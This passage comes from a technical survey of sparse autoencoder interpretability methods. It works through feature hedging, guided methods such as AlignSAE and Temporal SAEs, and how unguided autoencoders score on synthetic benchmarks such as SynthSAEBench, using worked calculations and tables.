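| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Latent includes some f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Latent includes some f₂ if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Latent includes some negative f₂ |

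The signs agree in every row. In the independent case, the decoder offset also contained 0.2 of f₂, as the calculation predicts. When f₂ occurred only with f₁, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁, slightly more than the predicted fifth. The prediction is lower because it assumes a latent that is only on or off, whereas a trained latent can take a larger value when both features are present. The straight line that best fits the three possible activations in that experiment has a ratio of 0.25, which matches the trained latent.

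A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated but could also occur separately. In that case, a latent that includes some f₂ fires on extra examples, and the penalty discourages those firings. A negative f₂ component causes no extra firings, and neither does a positive one if f₂ never appears without f₁. If a label fixes when a latent fires, tilting the decoder likewise leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so limiting that number cannot correct the tilt. With a second latent, Chanin and colleagues recovered both features under positive and negative correlation.

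To look for hedging in a language model, they added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the enlarged version and the original. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, their directions should move along those of the new latents. The change in the old latents projected more strongly onto the new directions than onto 64 random ones at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the projection onto the new directions was much larger in the small dictionaries. One added latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of that direction tracked the HTML attribute used to link them. Random directions are a lenient comparison, though, because trained directions tend to lie where activations vary most, so almost any change to an old latent may overlap more with them than with random directions.

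### When free latents must be uncorrelated with labelled ones

If B needs its own latent, a guided method must leave a latent free for it. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one latent for each labelled concept and leaves at least 10,000 others free. It adds three terms to the loss. The first trains the correct reserved latent to be the most active, and the second trains the reserved latents to predict the answer to a question. The third penalizes the squared correlation between reserved and free latents, to keep information about labelled concepts out of the free ones.

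In the French and Paris example, that last penalty works against the remedy. The correlation between A and B is 0.5, so a free latent that tracked B accurately would be penalized. To have zero correlation with A's latent, it would have to respond to B only one-sixth as strongly when A is present as when A is absent, since 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

Satisfying the penalty completely restores the whole tilt. With one labelled latent z_A and free latents z_j, the decoder directions that minimise squared error satisfy

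Cov(z_A, a) = Var(z_A)w_A + Σ_j Cov(z_A, z_j)w_j

If every correlation with a free latent is zero, the sum disappears, leaving the formula for a latent on its own. For an on-off label, the solution to that formula is the difference of class means, A + 0.5B, however many free latents there are. A weak penalty would leave the direction somewhere between A + 0.5B and A.

Labelling B as well would avoid the problem, because the penalty does not apply between two reserved latents. But the labelling term assumes one correct concept per example, so it would need to change. Yang and colleagues use two kinds of question. The assumption suits the simpler kind, which concerns one relation, such as a person's birth city. The other kind combines two relations, such as the classmate of someone's mentor.

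### A label that covers two features

A label can also mark something that is not a planted feature. Suppose A is "French", B is "Spanish" and the label is "Romance language". A and B never occur together, and each is present in 10% of examples. The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5) for labelled examples and (0, 0) for the others. The difference between these means has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each planted feature.

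The direction's tilt depends on the mix of features in the labelled examples. If French makes up 75% of them, the difference is (0.75, 0.25) and its cosine to A is 0.949. At 90%, the cosine is 0.994. So when the features never overlap, a label that includes a few examples of another feature tilts the direction only slightly.

Spare latents do not repair this label as they repaired the previous one. Let the labelled latent equal 1 for either language and add one free latent. The sparsest exact reconstruction uses the labelled latent alone for one language and both latents for the other:

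French: (1, 0) = B + (A − B)

Spanish: (0, 1) = B

The labelled latent now points exactly along "Spanish" but still fires on French, and the free latent points along "French minus Spanish". Swapping the languages gives an equally good solution, so a small difference in how often they occur could determine which language the labelled latent points along.

With two free latents, the labelled one is unnecessary for reconstruction. The free latents could represent the languages while the labelled latent had a decoder direction of zero, and its firing would still follow the label perfectly. Similarly, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one match between concepts and latents comes from the training objective and need not reflect how the language model organises those concepts.

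### Pairs that change both features

With paired inputs, the outcome depends on what changes together and by how much. Let A be gender and B formality. If every pair changes both by the same amount t, the difference between the activations is

δ = (t, t) = t(A + B)

One latent along A + B reconstructs every pair with one active unit, while latents along the planted directions need two. A sparsity limit therefore favours the sum, which has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each feature. If formality always changes by half as much as gender, the learned direction is A + 0.5B, as in the French and Paris example. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the failure with a normal distribution squeezed onto a line, where the amounts vary continuously but only in one direction.

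If the two amounts vary continuously and independently but are never exactly zero, representing each pair of amounts takes two active units, whether the units use the planted directions or any other two distinct directions. As with two features that fire on every example, the count of active units therefore cannot distinguish the planted directions from the others.

In practice, training limits the sum of absolute values, which can depend on the choice of axes. The table compares the average sum for the planted directions with that for the two directions halfway between them, A + B and B − A, scaled to unit length.

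| Distribution of each change | Planted directions | Halfway directions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Normal with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

When the changes follow a Laplace distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the planted directions give a lower loss than rotated ones. When the changes are normally distributed, every rotation gives the same loss, and when they are uniform, directions halfway between the planted ones give a lower loss. A planted-feature experiment could therefore succeed or fail because of the distribution its generator draws from.

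Pairs that change one feature alone would break the tie. Under an exact count, any fraction of such pairs is enough if each feature sometimes changes alone. Under the absolute-value penalty with uniform changes, a pair with one change has an average penalty of 0.50 with the planted directions and 0.71 with the halfway ones. These pairs must make up about 22% of the data before the planted directions have the lower penalty overall. The approximation used in training can therefore require much more varied data than the theorem does.

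### The Temporal SAE loss

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use token order to separate lasting features from brief ones. They divide the variables behind each token into high-level ones, such as meaning and intent, and low-level ones, such as a word's grammatical gender. Their method rests on two assumptions:

- Temporal consistency: two tokens from the same sequence have similar high-level variables.
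- Hierarchical representation: the high-level variables alone reconstruct the activation to within a small error, and the low-level variables account for the rest.

The autoencoder accordingly has a high-level block, which contains 20% of the latents in the main experiments, and a low-level block. Training uses batches of N pairs of neighbouring tokens. For pair i, let uᵢ be the values of the high-level latents at the later token and vᵢ their values at the earlier one. The loss is

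Loss = Σᵢ (‖aᵢ − â_high,i‖² + ‖aᵢ − â_all,i‖²) + αC

C = −(1/N) Σᵢ [log(exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ))) + log(exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uⱼ, vᵢ)))]

Here â_high uses only the high-level latents, while â_all uses every latent. The weight α is 1 in the main experiments. The contrastive term C compares true pairs of neighbouring tokens with mismatched pairs. It falls when the high-level codes are similar within true pairs and dissimilar within mismatched ones. A penalty on the change between neighbouring tokens alone would be zero if the high-level latents never varied. The mismatched pairs prevent this trivial solution, because a constant code makes all pairs look alike and so does badly on C.

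The two reconstruction errors can produce hedging even in a large dictionary. Suppose A is a high-level feature and B a low-level one, with the same rates as in the French and Paris example, and each has a latent that fires exactly when the feature is present. Because â_high does not include B's latent, the first error pulls A's decoder direction towards A + 0.5B. The second error pulls it back towards A. With equal weights, the total error is smallest at A + 0.31B, which has a cosine of 0.954 with A.

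Chanin and colleagues found the same conflict in Matryoshka SAEs, which also require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. In a test with one parent feature and three child features that occurred only with it, a weight of 0.25 on the inner error gave a nearly perfect dictionary. This worked because hedging added the child features to the parent's encoder while absorption, an effect of sparsity, subtracted them. When the child features had different rates, no single weight balanced the two effects for all three.

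### What the contrastive term treats as high-level

The contrastive term depends on how long a feature lasts. Consider an on-off feature that stays on from one token to the next with probability 0.98 and switches on with probability 0.005. In the long run, its base rate p is the same at every token, so

p = 0.98p + 0.005(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.005/0.025 = 0.2. The feature is on at two neighbouring tokens with probability 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196, so the correlation between them is

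(0.196 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.975

The feature typically stays active for 50 tokens at a time. It could be a topic such as chess, or a formatting state such as being inside a code block. If two features have the same probabilities and strengths and occur independently of everything else, swapping their names doesn't change the loss, so the method could put either one in the high-level block.

The dependence is clearer in an approximation that Bhalla and colleagues suggest for future work. When similarities are small, each half of C is roughly the average similarity between tokens from different pairs minus the average similarity between neighbours, plus a constant. If all codes also have about the same length, a feature with its own latent lowers this quantity by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between neighbours.

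| Feature | Stays on | Switches on | Base rate p | Correlation ρ | p(1 − p)ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common topic | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.975 | 0.156 |
| Formatting state | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.975 | 0.156 |
| Rare topic | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| Comma, placed at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract feature lasting one token | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 | about 0 |

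The last row might be the moment when a story contradicts an earlier claim. Recognising it could require understanding the whole passage, but the contrastive term does no more to push it into the high-level block than it does for a comma. The term also favours common features, since the rare topic lasts as long as the common one but reduces the loss only about a sixteenth as much.

Comparing tokens that are further apart would help if topics outlast formatting. Suppose a topic has a stay-on probability of 0.998 and a switch-on probability of 0.0005, which keeps its base rate at 0.2. Its correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.998, close to the formatting state's 0.975. At a distance of 24 tokens, the correlation is 0.94 for the topic and 0.54 for the formatting state. Bhalla and colleagues also trained a version that compares each token with a random earlier one from a window of about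 this length. This comparison still could not separate two states of equal duration, or identify an abstract feature that lasts for one token.

### Rotating the high-level code

Even when the high-level block contains the right features, the contrastive term cannot assign one latent to each. It depends on the codes only through their cosines, and rotating every code by the same matrix R preserves lengths and dot products:

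(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v

If the decoder rotates in the opposite direction, both reconstructions also stay the same. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this symmetry for any loss that depends only on similarities or distances between codes. *CCAR* (2026) points out that it also applies to supervised contrastive learning, where labels determine which examples form a pair.

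Only sparsity and the rule that latents cannot be negative are therefore left to determine the axes. Suppose some tokens contain only topic A, with code (1, 0), and others only topic B, with code (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the negative value breaks the rule. Any rotation that does more than reorder the latents also produces a negative value, because two perpendicular codes without negative values cannot share an active latent. Wang and colleagues prove a similar, general result for a contrastive loss based on squared similarities, where the axes are unique if every class has at least one example that belongs only to it.

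When one topic occurs only within another, no example contains the narrower topic alone. Let A be "chess" and B "chess openings". The possible codes are (1, 0) for A alone and (1, 1) for both. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which contain no negative values. The decoder directions become A − B and A + B, scaled to unit length, so each latent mixes the two topics.

Sparsity can make this worse. The planted axes need one active latent when A appears alone and two when both topics appear, while the rotated axes need two and one. If B accompanies A 60% of the time, the planted axes average 1.6 active latents per chess token and the rotated axes average 1.4. An autoencoder with a limited number of active latents therefore has more room for other features if it uses the rotated axes.

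### Scores that reveal or miss the shift

The table scores one latent from each of five examples. This is the labelled latent in the first three examples and the latent along A + B in the last two. Cosine and F1 compare that latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction, or with A if both features are equally close. Explained variance covers the whole reconstruction of A and B.

| Example | Cosine | F1 | Explained variance |
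|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate label for A, no latent for B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Label for "A or B", no other latent | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Label for "A or B", one free latent | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Pairs that change A and B equally | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B occurs only with A, rotated code | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Decoder cosine reveals every shift except the one in the labelled latent that points along one language but fires on two. F1 detects that error but misses the tilted directions. A cosine cutoff of 0.8 would count the French latent as recovered despite its 27-degree error. Comparing a latent's firing with the label itself misses both labelling problems. Yang and colleagues' main accuracy score measures how reliably each concept activates its assigned latent, and it has this weakness. However, they also test whether changing a latent changes the model's answer.

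Correlation between values can similarly miss errors in features learned from pairs. When gender and formality always change equally, a latent for their sum correlates perfectly with either one. Testing on new pairs that change one feature at a time would lower the correlation to 0.71 if the amounts of change have equal variance for both features. Comparing training runs could reveal the arbitrary rotations that occur when changes are normally distributed, but not the halfway directions favoured by uniformly distributed changes, because every run could learn the same wrong directions.

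Recovery scores would not show that a formatting state had ended up in the high-level block, since its latent can match the planted feature perfectly. The experimenter has to record which planted features are abstract and check which block each one ends up in, with a separate average for abstract features that last only one token. The smoothness score that Bhalla and colleagues report would not help, because it takes each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, and averages these over latents. In the on-off setup, a topic feature that switches on once and a comma feature that switches on forty times both have a largest jump of 1.

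Explained variance can improve as a direction gets worse. In the French and Paris example, a latent that points exactly along A explains 50% of the variance, while the tilted one explains 62.5%. On new data in which B occurs in 20% of examples whether or not A is present, the exact latent still explains 50%, but the tilted one explains only 37.5%. An experimenter who controls the generator can run this check by removing the correlation from the test data and leaving the trained dictionary unchanged.

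## What unguided autoencoders recover from synthetic activations

An unguided autoencoder is the control in any test of guidance, so its score determines how much a guided method can gain. In tests from 2026, unguided autoencoders recovered anywhere from almost none to 99.9% of the planted features.

In the Conjecture study mentioned earlier, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported in 2022 that a simple SAE could recover planted features from synthetic activations if its sparsity penalty was suitable. Such tests typically planted only about two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues consider that too easy, because dictionaries for language models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension.

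### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with random directions and strengths close to 1. On average, 20 features fired on each example. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

The experiment compared four architectures. TopK keeps the 20 largest latent values on each example. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per example across a batch, so some examples can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. The fourth was the Matryoshka design from the previous section. The table shows the share of planted features that have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one latent.

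| Architecture | Equal firing rates | Varied firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal firing rates, the three unsuccessful architectures still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied rates, all four explained about 71%.

The planted directions have so little advantage here because random overlaps make many silent features appear to be firing. Suppose an encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each planted direction. If 20 features fire with strength 1, the dot product for a silent feature is the sum of 20 random overlaps, which has a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. There are 3,180 silent features, so around 40 of them will exceed 1 by chance, twice the number of features that are firing. Another linear encoder would not help much, because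 this interference is about equally strong in every direction. An autoencoder that encodes in a single pass may therefore reconstruct the data just as well with other directions.

TopK found the planted directions anyway. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on how many features can be active in each example leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call its advantage an artefact of the simple data, because on language-model activations a trained TopK autoencoder scored little better than versions with random, frozen parts. But they argue that those scores can't establish whether an autoencoder has found real features. If they are right, the scores also can't establish that TopK's advantage disappears on language-model activations.

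In the test with varied firing rates, the most common features fired on about one example in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. Given how Korznikov and colleagues drew the rates, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. TopK's score of 43% counts every feature equally, so it looks like a failure even though the features TopK missed hardly ever fire.

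### SynthSAEBench-16k

SynthSAEBench-16k is the standard dataset in the SynthSAEBench benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and the trees extend three levels below the root. A child can fire only when its parent fires, and two children of the same parent never fire together. Weak random correlations link features across the whole dataset. Firing rates fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and an average of 34 features fire per example.

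Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on this dataset, using five architectures and seven sparsity levels, each with the recommended 4,096 latents. Their MCC on decoder directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, whereas random directions would score about 0.15. They clearly learned something about the planted features, but a cosine of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38 degrees between a learned direction and a planted one.

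Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, although their reconstructions were poor. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so no sparsity level gave a near-perfect score. Supervised classifiers trained on the 4,096 most common features reached a mean F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain most of the information that the autoencoders miss. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because each had a firing threshold tuned for its feature, while an autoencoder latent counted as firing at any value above zero.

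Part of the shortfall comes from dictionary size. With four planted features for every latent, an autoencoder can reduce its error by blending features, the hedging described in the previous section. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect language models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. They attribute the weakness to the autoencoders and their training, since the data satisfy the assumption that features are linear directions. Their experiment supports this for dictionaries that are too small, but it doesn't show how well the same architectures would do with 16,384 latents.

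### How matching pursuit reconstructs without the features

The fifth architecture, matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. It chooses latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

This procedure can correct mistakes from a single pass. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, features 1 and 2 fired with strengths 2 and 1, but dot products gave 1.5 and 0. Matching pursuit also starts with 1.5 for feature 1. Subtracting that feature's contribution leaves (0, 0.87), which has a dot product of 0.75 with feature 2. After two steps, the estimates are 1.5 and 0.75, and further steps bring them closer to 2 and 1.

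The same flexibility allows matching pursuit to reconstruct activations using the wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 without changing the number of features, which increased the overlap between features. Explained variance fell for every other architecture but rose for matching pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 declined.

Chance alignment can account for this. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given activation captures on average about 0.9% of its squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256. Matching pursuit can then repeat the search on the remainder. By a rough estimate, 25 such steps would capture a sixth of the squared length in 1,536 dimensions and two thirds in 256, even with no planted features in the dictionary. A single-pass encoder gains less from chance alignment because it selects all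 its latents at once and can't adjust for the overlap between them.

A more powerful encoder is therefore not necessarily a better control. If a guided method also changes the encoder, an improvement in reconstruction may be unrelated to the guiding signal.

### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a much smaller dictionary with a stricter matching standard. He planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight firing on an average example, and trained a plain SAE with a penalty on the sum of its latent values. A feature counted as matched only if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it.

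The experiment followed a protocol from an open problem about nested features, where one feature fires only when another does. In theory, the best sparse dictionary should merge two nested features by using one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child. The protocol varies the share of nested pairs, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents to find when the dictionary merges features instead of recovering them.

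Plascencia trained autoencoders under ten combinations of settings, with 20 random starts each. None recovered all 256 features, and none merged a pair. The best combination matched 3.6% of the features on average, although reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout. The median planted feature had a best cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for random directions.

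Training for twice as many updates at one promising setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also ran all 165 combinations in the protocol with a faster, more standard training method. None of the resulting 3,300 autoencoders recovered the full dictionary either, and the best average match was 4.6%.

The nesting itself made little difference, but the protocol doesn't isolate its effect, because increasing the share of nested pairs also makes more features rare. A nested child fires on one example in 1,024, compared with one in 32 for an ordinary feature.

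The sparsity penalty is a more likely cause of the poor recovery. At one typical setting, about 78 latents were active on each example, compared with six planted features. Plascencia counted any latent above 10⁻⁸ as active, so this total includes latents with tiny values. With more active latents than dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations without finding the planted directions. Raising the penalty improved recovery up to 0.003, but recovery worsened at 0.01, the highest value tested. The experiment shows that this type of penalty fails over a wide range, but it does not show that an autoencoder with a fixed limit of six or eight active latents would fail on the same data.

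### Which features an ideal dictionary recovers first

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a dictionary with too few latents should still recover the most common features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. Let pᵢ be the share of examples on which feature i fires, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

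pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C depends on how accurate the match must be, but not on the size of the dictionary. The theorem applies to any dictionary whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It also requires that the number of active latents is correct, that feature strengths vary enough, and that for every pair of features, each fires without the other at some minimum rate.

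T(m) measures the error that a dictionary of this size can hardly avoid, because it has no latents for the remaining features. Misrepresenting a much more common feature would add too much to that error, so a near-optimal dictionary must represent the combinations in which the common feature appears. The proof then isolates individual features by comparing combinations. For example, if one pair of latents spans the plane of features 1 and 2, and another spans the plane of features 1 and 3, the two planes intersect along feature 1.

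The guarantee can cover few features. If firing rates fall in proportion to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and feature i qualifies if i is at most √(m/C). With 4,096 latents and C = 1, the guarantee covers only the 64 most common features. Peng and colleagues report that simulated autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

The guarantee may not cover any feature in SynthSAEBench-16k. The 12,288 features outside the 4,096 most common each fire on at least 0.05% of examples, so T(4,096) is at least 6. The most common feature has p = 0.4, so no feature qualifies if C is 1 or more. Yet the trained autoencoders reached an MCC of up to 0.79, so failing to meet the condition is a poor predictor of what training will find.

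Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries had a latent for every feature, so T(m) was zero and the condition held for all 3,200. The theorem still did not apply, because it describes near-optimal dictionaries. The lowest possible error was zero, and the trained autoencoders left about 30% of the variance unexplained.

When firing rates varied, the autoencoders recovered common features first, which matches the theory. This is only modest support, because any method that minimises average error can be expected to favour common features.

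Peng and colleagues also extend the theorem to parents and children, but here it guarantees only that latents fire at the right times, not that their decoder directions are correct, because of the ambiguity described earlier for "dog" and "golden retriever". They also suggest that recovery need not improve steadily with dictionary size. For example, "pet" could have two children, "dog" and "cat", one of which is always present with it. A dictionary with one latent for this family would use it for all pets. With two, it would have one latent for dogs and one for cats, each including the "pet" direction, and none that fires for every pet. With three, it could again have a latent for "pet". A score for "pet" alone could therefore fall and then rise as the dictionary grows.

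### Why the results differ so much

The table compares the three sets of data. Interference is the typical dot product for a silent feature, divided by the strength of an active one. It is roughly the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions.

| Planted features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Active features | Interference | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 0.45 | 3,200 |
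| 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 | 0.21 | 4,096 |
| 256 | 64 | 4 | up to 8 | 0.35 | 128–512 |

The number of features per dimension is a poor guide to difficulty. SynthSAEBench has five times as many features per dimension as Plascencia's data, but less interference, because its active features are spread over many more dimensions. The lower interference may explain why autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench did reasonably well despite its correlations and hierarchy. Data that is more realistic in one respect can be easier in another, although Korznikov and colleagues expected more realistic data to be harder than theirs.

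Correlation had a smaller effect in SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations, F1 fell slightly, while explained variance rose for most architectures. They suspect that overlap and hierarchy mattered more. Making feature strengths more variable improved MCC because strong firings made the directions easier to find, but it lowered F1 because weak firings were hard to distinguish from interference.

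Dictionary size and the method of enforcing sparsity can matter as much as the data. In Plascencia's experiment, doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the average match from 0.1% to 3.6%. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equal firing rates, limiting the number of active latents in each example, rather than on average across examples, raised recovery from 0.1% to 99.9%.

The results also depend on the scoring threshold. At Plascencia's best penalty for 256 latents, about 9% of features had a latent above a cosine similarity of 0.90, but only 0.5% counted as matched at a threshold of 0.95.

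### What this means for a test of guidance

Suppose a researcher labels 100 features, chosen at random from Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200, and the guided autoencoder recovers all of them. The benefit of the labels depends on the control:

| Control | Labelled features recovered without guidance | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, equal firing rates | 100 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, equal firing rates | 0 | 100 |
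| TopK, varied firing rates | 43 | 57 |
| BatchTopK, varied firing rates | about 8 | about 92 |

The guided result is the same in every row, but the labels seem useless in the first row and essential in the second. If the researcher had instead labelled the 100 most common features, the gain with varied firing rates would have been close to zero, because the unguided autoencoders already recover most of those features.

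Guidance could improve recovery most for rare features, but testing it on them introduces a confound. To label a feature that fires once in 100,000 examples, a researcher would probably collect extra examples that contain it. This would make the feature more common in the training data, which could be enough for an unguided autoencoder to find it. The control therefore has to train on the same enriched data, without the labels.

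## Experiments with guidance on synthetic activations

Researchers have used pairs of inputs, token order and agreement between dictionaries to guide dictionary learning on synthetic activations. Older work on images adds some evidence about labels.

### Pairs that change up to seven of ten features

Joshi and colleagues tested the sparse-shift autoencoder on synthetic differences. For each example, they started with a vector of zeros, one per feature, and replaced some with draws from a uniform distribution. They multiplied this vector of changes by a dense matrix to get a difference vector, and trained the autoencoder on the results. They scored it by the MCC between the estimated and true changes, which measures activations rather than decoder directions.

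The baseline, "aff", is an affine autoencoder with the same encoder and decoder, trained on the same differences but without a sparsity limit. The table gives each method's mean score and reported spread.

| Features that vary | Most changes in one pair | Sparse-shift MCC | Affine MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 0.873 ± 0.056 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.835 ± 0.010 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.993 ± 0.001 | 0.769 ± 0.010 |

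The sparsity limit clearly helped, and recovery stayed close to perfect even when most of the features could change at once. The baseline's scores are weaker evidence of recovery than they appear, because a high MCC is easy to reach with few features. Without a sparsity limit, the autoencoder can learn any invertible blend of the planted changes. If the changes are independent with equal variance and the blend is a random rotation, the average MCC is 0.90 for two features and 0.83 for three, and no rotation of three features scores below 0.64. A score of 0.873 is therefore close to what an autoencoder would get by finding the right three-dimensional space without learning anything about the axes. For ten features, random blends would average at most 0.61. The affine autoencoder scored 0.769, so something besides the sparsity limit, perhaps the starting weights, had moved it towards the planted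 axes.

Both autoencoders were trained on differences, so the comparison measures the benefit of sparsity when both methods use pairs. Measuring the benefit of the pairs would require a control trained on single activations with the same sparsity limit. Even with that control, this generator could not show a benefit from pairing, because a difference vector and a single activation with a few active features are both a sparse vector multiplied by a matrix, apart from the signs of the strengths. In effect, the experiment is an ordinary dictionary-learning test with no more features than dimensions.

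Pairing should matter when many features are active in both inputs and only a few change. If all ten features were active in every input, an autoencoder trained on single activations would have no sparsity to exploit, but the differences between paired activations could still be sparse. The generator would also need noise, because subtracting two noisy activations cancels the shared features but doubles the variance of the noise.

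### How overlap could make the paired test harder

Uniform changes are an unfavourable case for the absolute-value limit used in training. In the earlier calculation with two perpendicular features, directions halfway between the planted ones gave a lower penalty than the planted directions unless about 22% of the pairs changed one feature alone. The near-perfect scores suggest that enough pairs in this experiment changed only some features.

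Overlap between the planted directions adds another requirement. Let the directions of features 1 and 2 have cosine μ, and let their changes be independent and symmetric around zero. Now replace d₂ with d₂ − εd₁ for a small ε, and let latent 1 report s₁ + εs₂ so that the reconstruction stays exact. This has two effects on the penalty:

- When feature 2 changes and feature 1 stays fixed, latent 1 becomes active and adds |ε| × |s₂|.
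- The new direction has length of about 1 − εμ. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces latent 2's value by the same factor, which saves about εμ × |s₂| whenever feature 2 changes.

The planted directions therefore resist small tilts of this kind only if

share of feature 2's changes in which feature 1 stays fixed > |μ|

For directions at 60 degrees, feature 1 must stay fixed in more than half of those pairs. The exact count in the theorem requires only that feature 1 sometimes stays fixed.

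If every pair changed the maximum number of features, chosen evenly, the share would be 1/2 in the three-feature test and 1/3 in the other two. About 30% of pairs of random directions in ten dimensions have a cosine above 1/3 or below -1/3. The score of 0.993 suggests that many pairs changed fewer than seven features or that the mixing matrix kept the directions well apart. This calculation omits the normalisation that Joshi and colleagues apply after the encoder, which could also change the condition. Varying the angles and the number of changed features separately would test the condition.

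### Three features that influence one another over time

Song and colleagues planted three features that followed their temporal model, with fixed delayed and same-token influences between features and a random matrix of feature directions. The trained model closely recovered both sets of influences, and each of its latents correlated strongly with one planted feature. This is a stricter test than recovering the features alone, because they also compared the learned influences with known values.

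The data favoured the method. In the conference version of the paper, Song and colleagues report that their synthetic experiments explicitly enforce the conditions of their theory. They also replace the theorem described earlier, because its variability condition cannot hold in the linear setting. Under the new theorem, the noise terms can be recovered up to order and sign, but the features remain mixed by an unknown invertible matrix unless the same-token links follow a restricted pattern.

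For one such pattern, the paper claims that choosing the fewest same-token links is enough to separate the features. This cannot be true in general, because the rewriting described in the theory section replaces every same-token link with delayed links and so always has the fewest same-token links. The training loss partly avoids this problem by penalising both kinds of link.

### A wrong description with an MCC of 0.99

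Two features show how a model can get the links wrong and still score well. Let each feature keep 80% of its strength from one token to the next, and let A also add half its strength to B at the same token:

A_t = 0.8A_{t−1} + noise

B_t = 0.5A_t + 0.8B_{t−1} + noise

Now define B′ = B − 0.5A. The same data satisfy

B′_t = 0.4A_{t−1} + 0.8B′_{t−1} + noise

The second description has a delayed link from A where the true one has a same-token link. Both have three nonzero coefficients and reproduce the activations with the same noise. But the wrong description has the lower loss, because the training penalty sums the coefficients' absolute values, which gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0 for the wrong description and 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 for the true one.

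If the two noise terms are independent with equal variance, the correlation between B′ and B is 0.98. Averaging this with the perfect correlation for A gives an MCC of 0.99. But the decoder direction for A is now A + 0.5B, which is 27 degrees from the planted direction if A and B are perpendicular. This is the same error as in the French and Paris example, and it barely lowers an MCC computed on activations.

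Song and colleagues' three-feature model recovered the links, so its coefficients evidently did not cause this problem. In larger tests, however, a high MCC alone would not show that the links or the decoder directions were correct.

### Scaling the temporal method to 1,024 dimensions

Song and colleagues repeated the synthetic test at sizes from 128 to 1,024 dimensions. At each size they trained on 50 million samples, about the number of tokens they used when training on a real language model. The MCC stayed at about 0.9, and total training time grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

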